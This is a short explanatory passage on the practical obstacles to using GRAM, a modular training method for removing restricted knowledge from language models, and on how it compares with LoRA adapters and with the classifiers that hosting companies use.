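Anthropic said in July 2026 that GRAM had not been applied to any of its production models and that "we're not sure it ever will be". Roland and colleagues concede that using GRAM in production would take considerable effort and add complexity that leading developers may prefer to avoid.

Some of that effort comes before training, when the developer has to choose the subjects, label a very large corpus and set the size of each module. Correcting a mistake, such as the unadjusted setting in GRAM's largest run, could require repeating the whole run, which would be far more expensive for a frontier model.

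The training program also needs a separate optimiser for each group of weights and must keep each batch from updating the wrong weights. GRAM's experiments used dense transformers, in which the core processes every token, so a developer with a mixture-of-experts model would have to adapt the method. Nobody has shown that the separation survives post-training.

LoRA adapters are a simpler alternative, and they matched GRAM in its main test. A developer that has good labels and needs only one restricted subject at a time therefore has little reason to change how it pretrains its models.

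Open-weight developers cannot rely on classifiers, so they have more to gain from removing knowledge before release than companies that host their models have from withholding it. A hosting company can update its classifiers whenever it finds a weakness, and would probably keep them even if it adopted modules. Anthropic, which helped develop GRAM, sells access to closed models.
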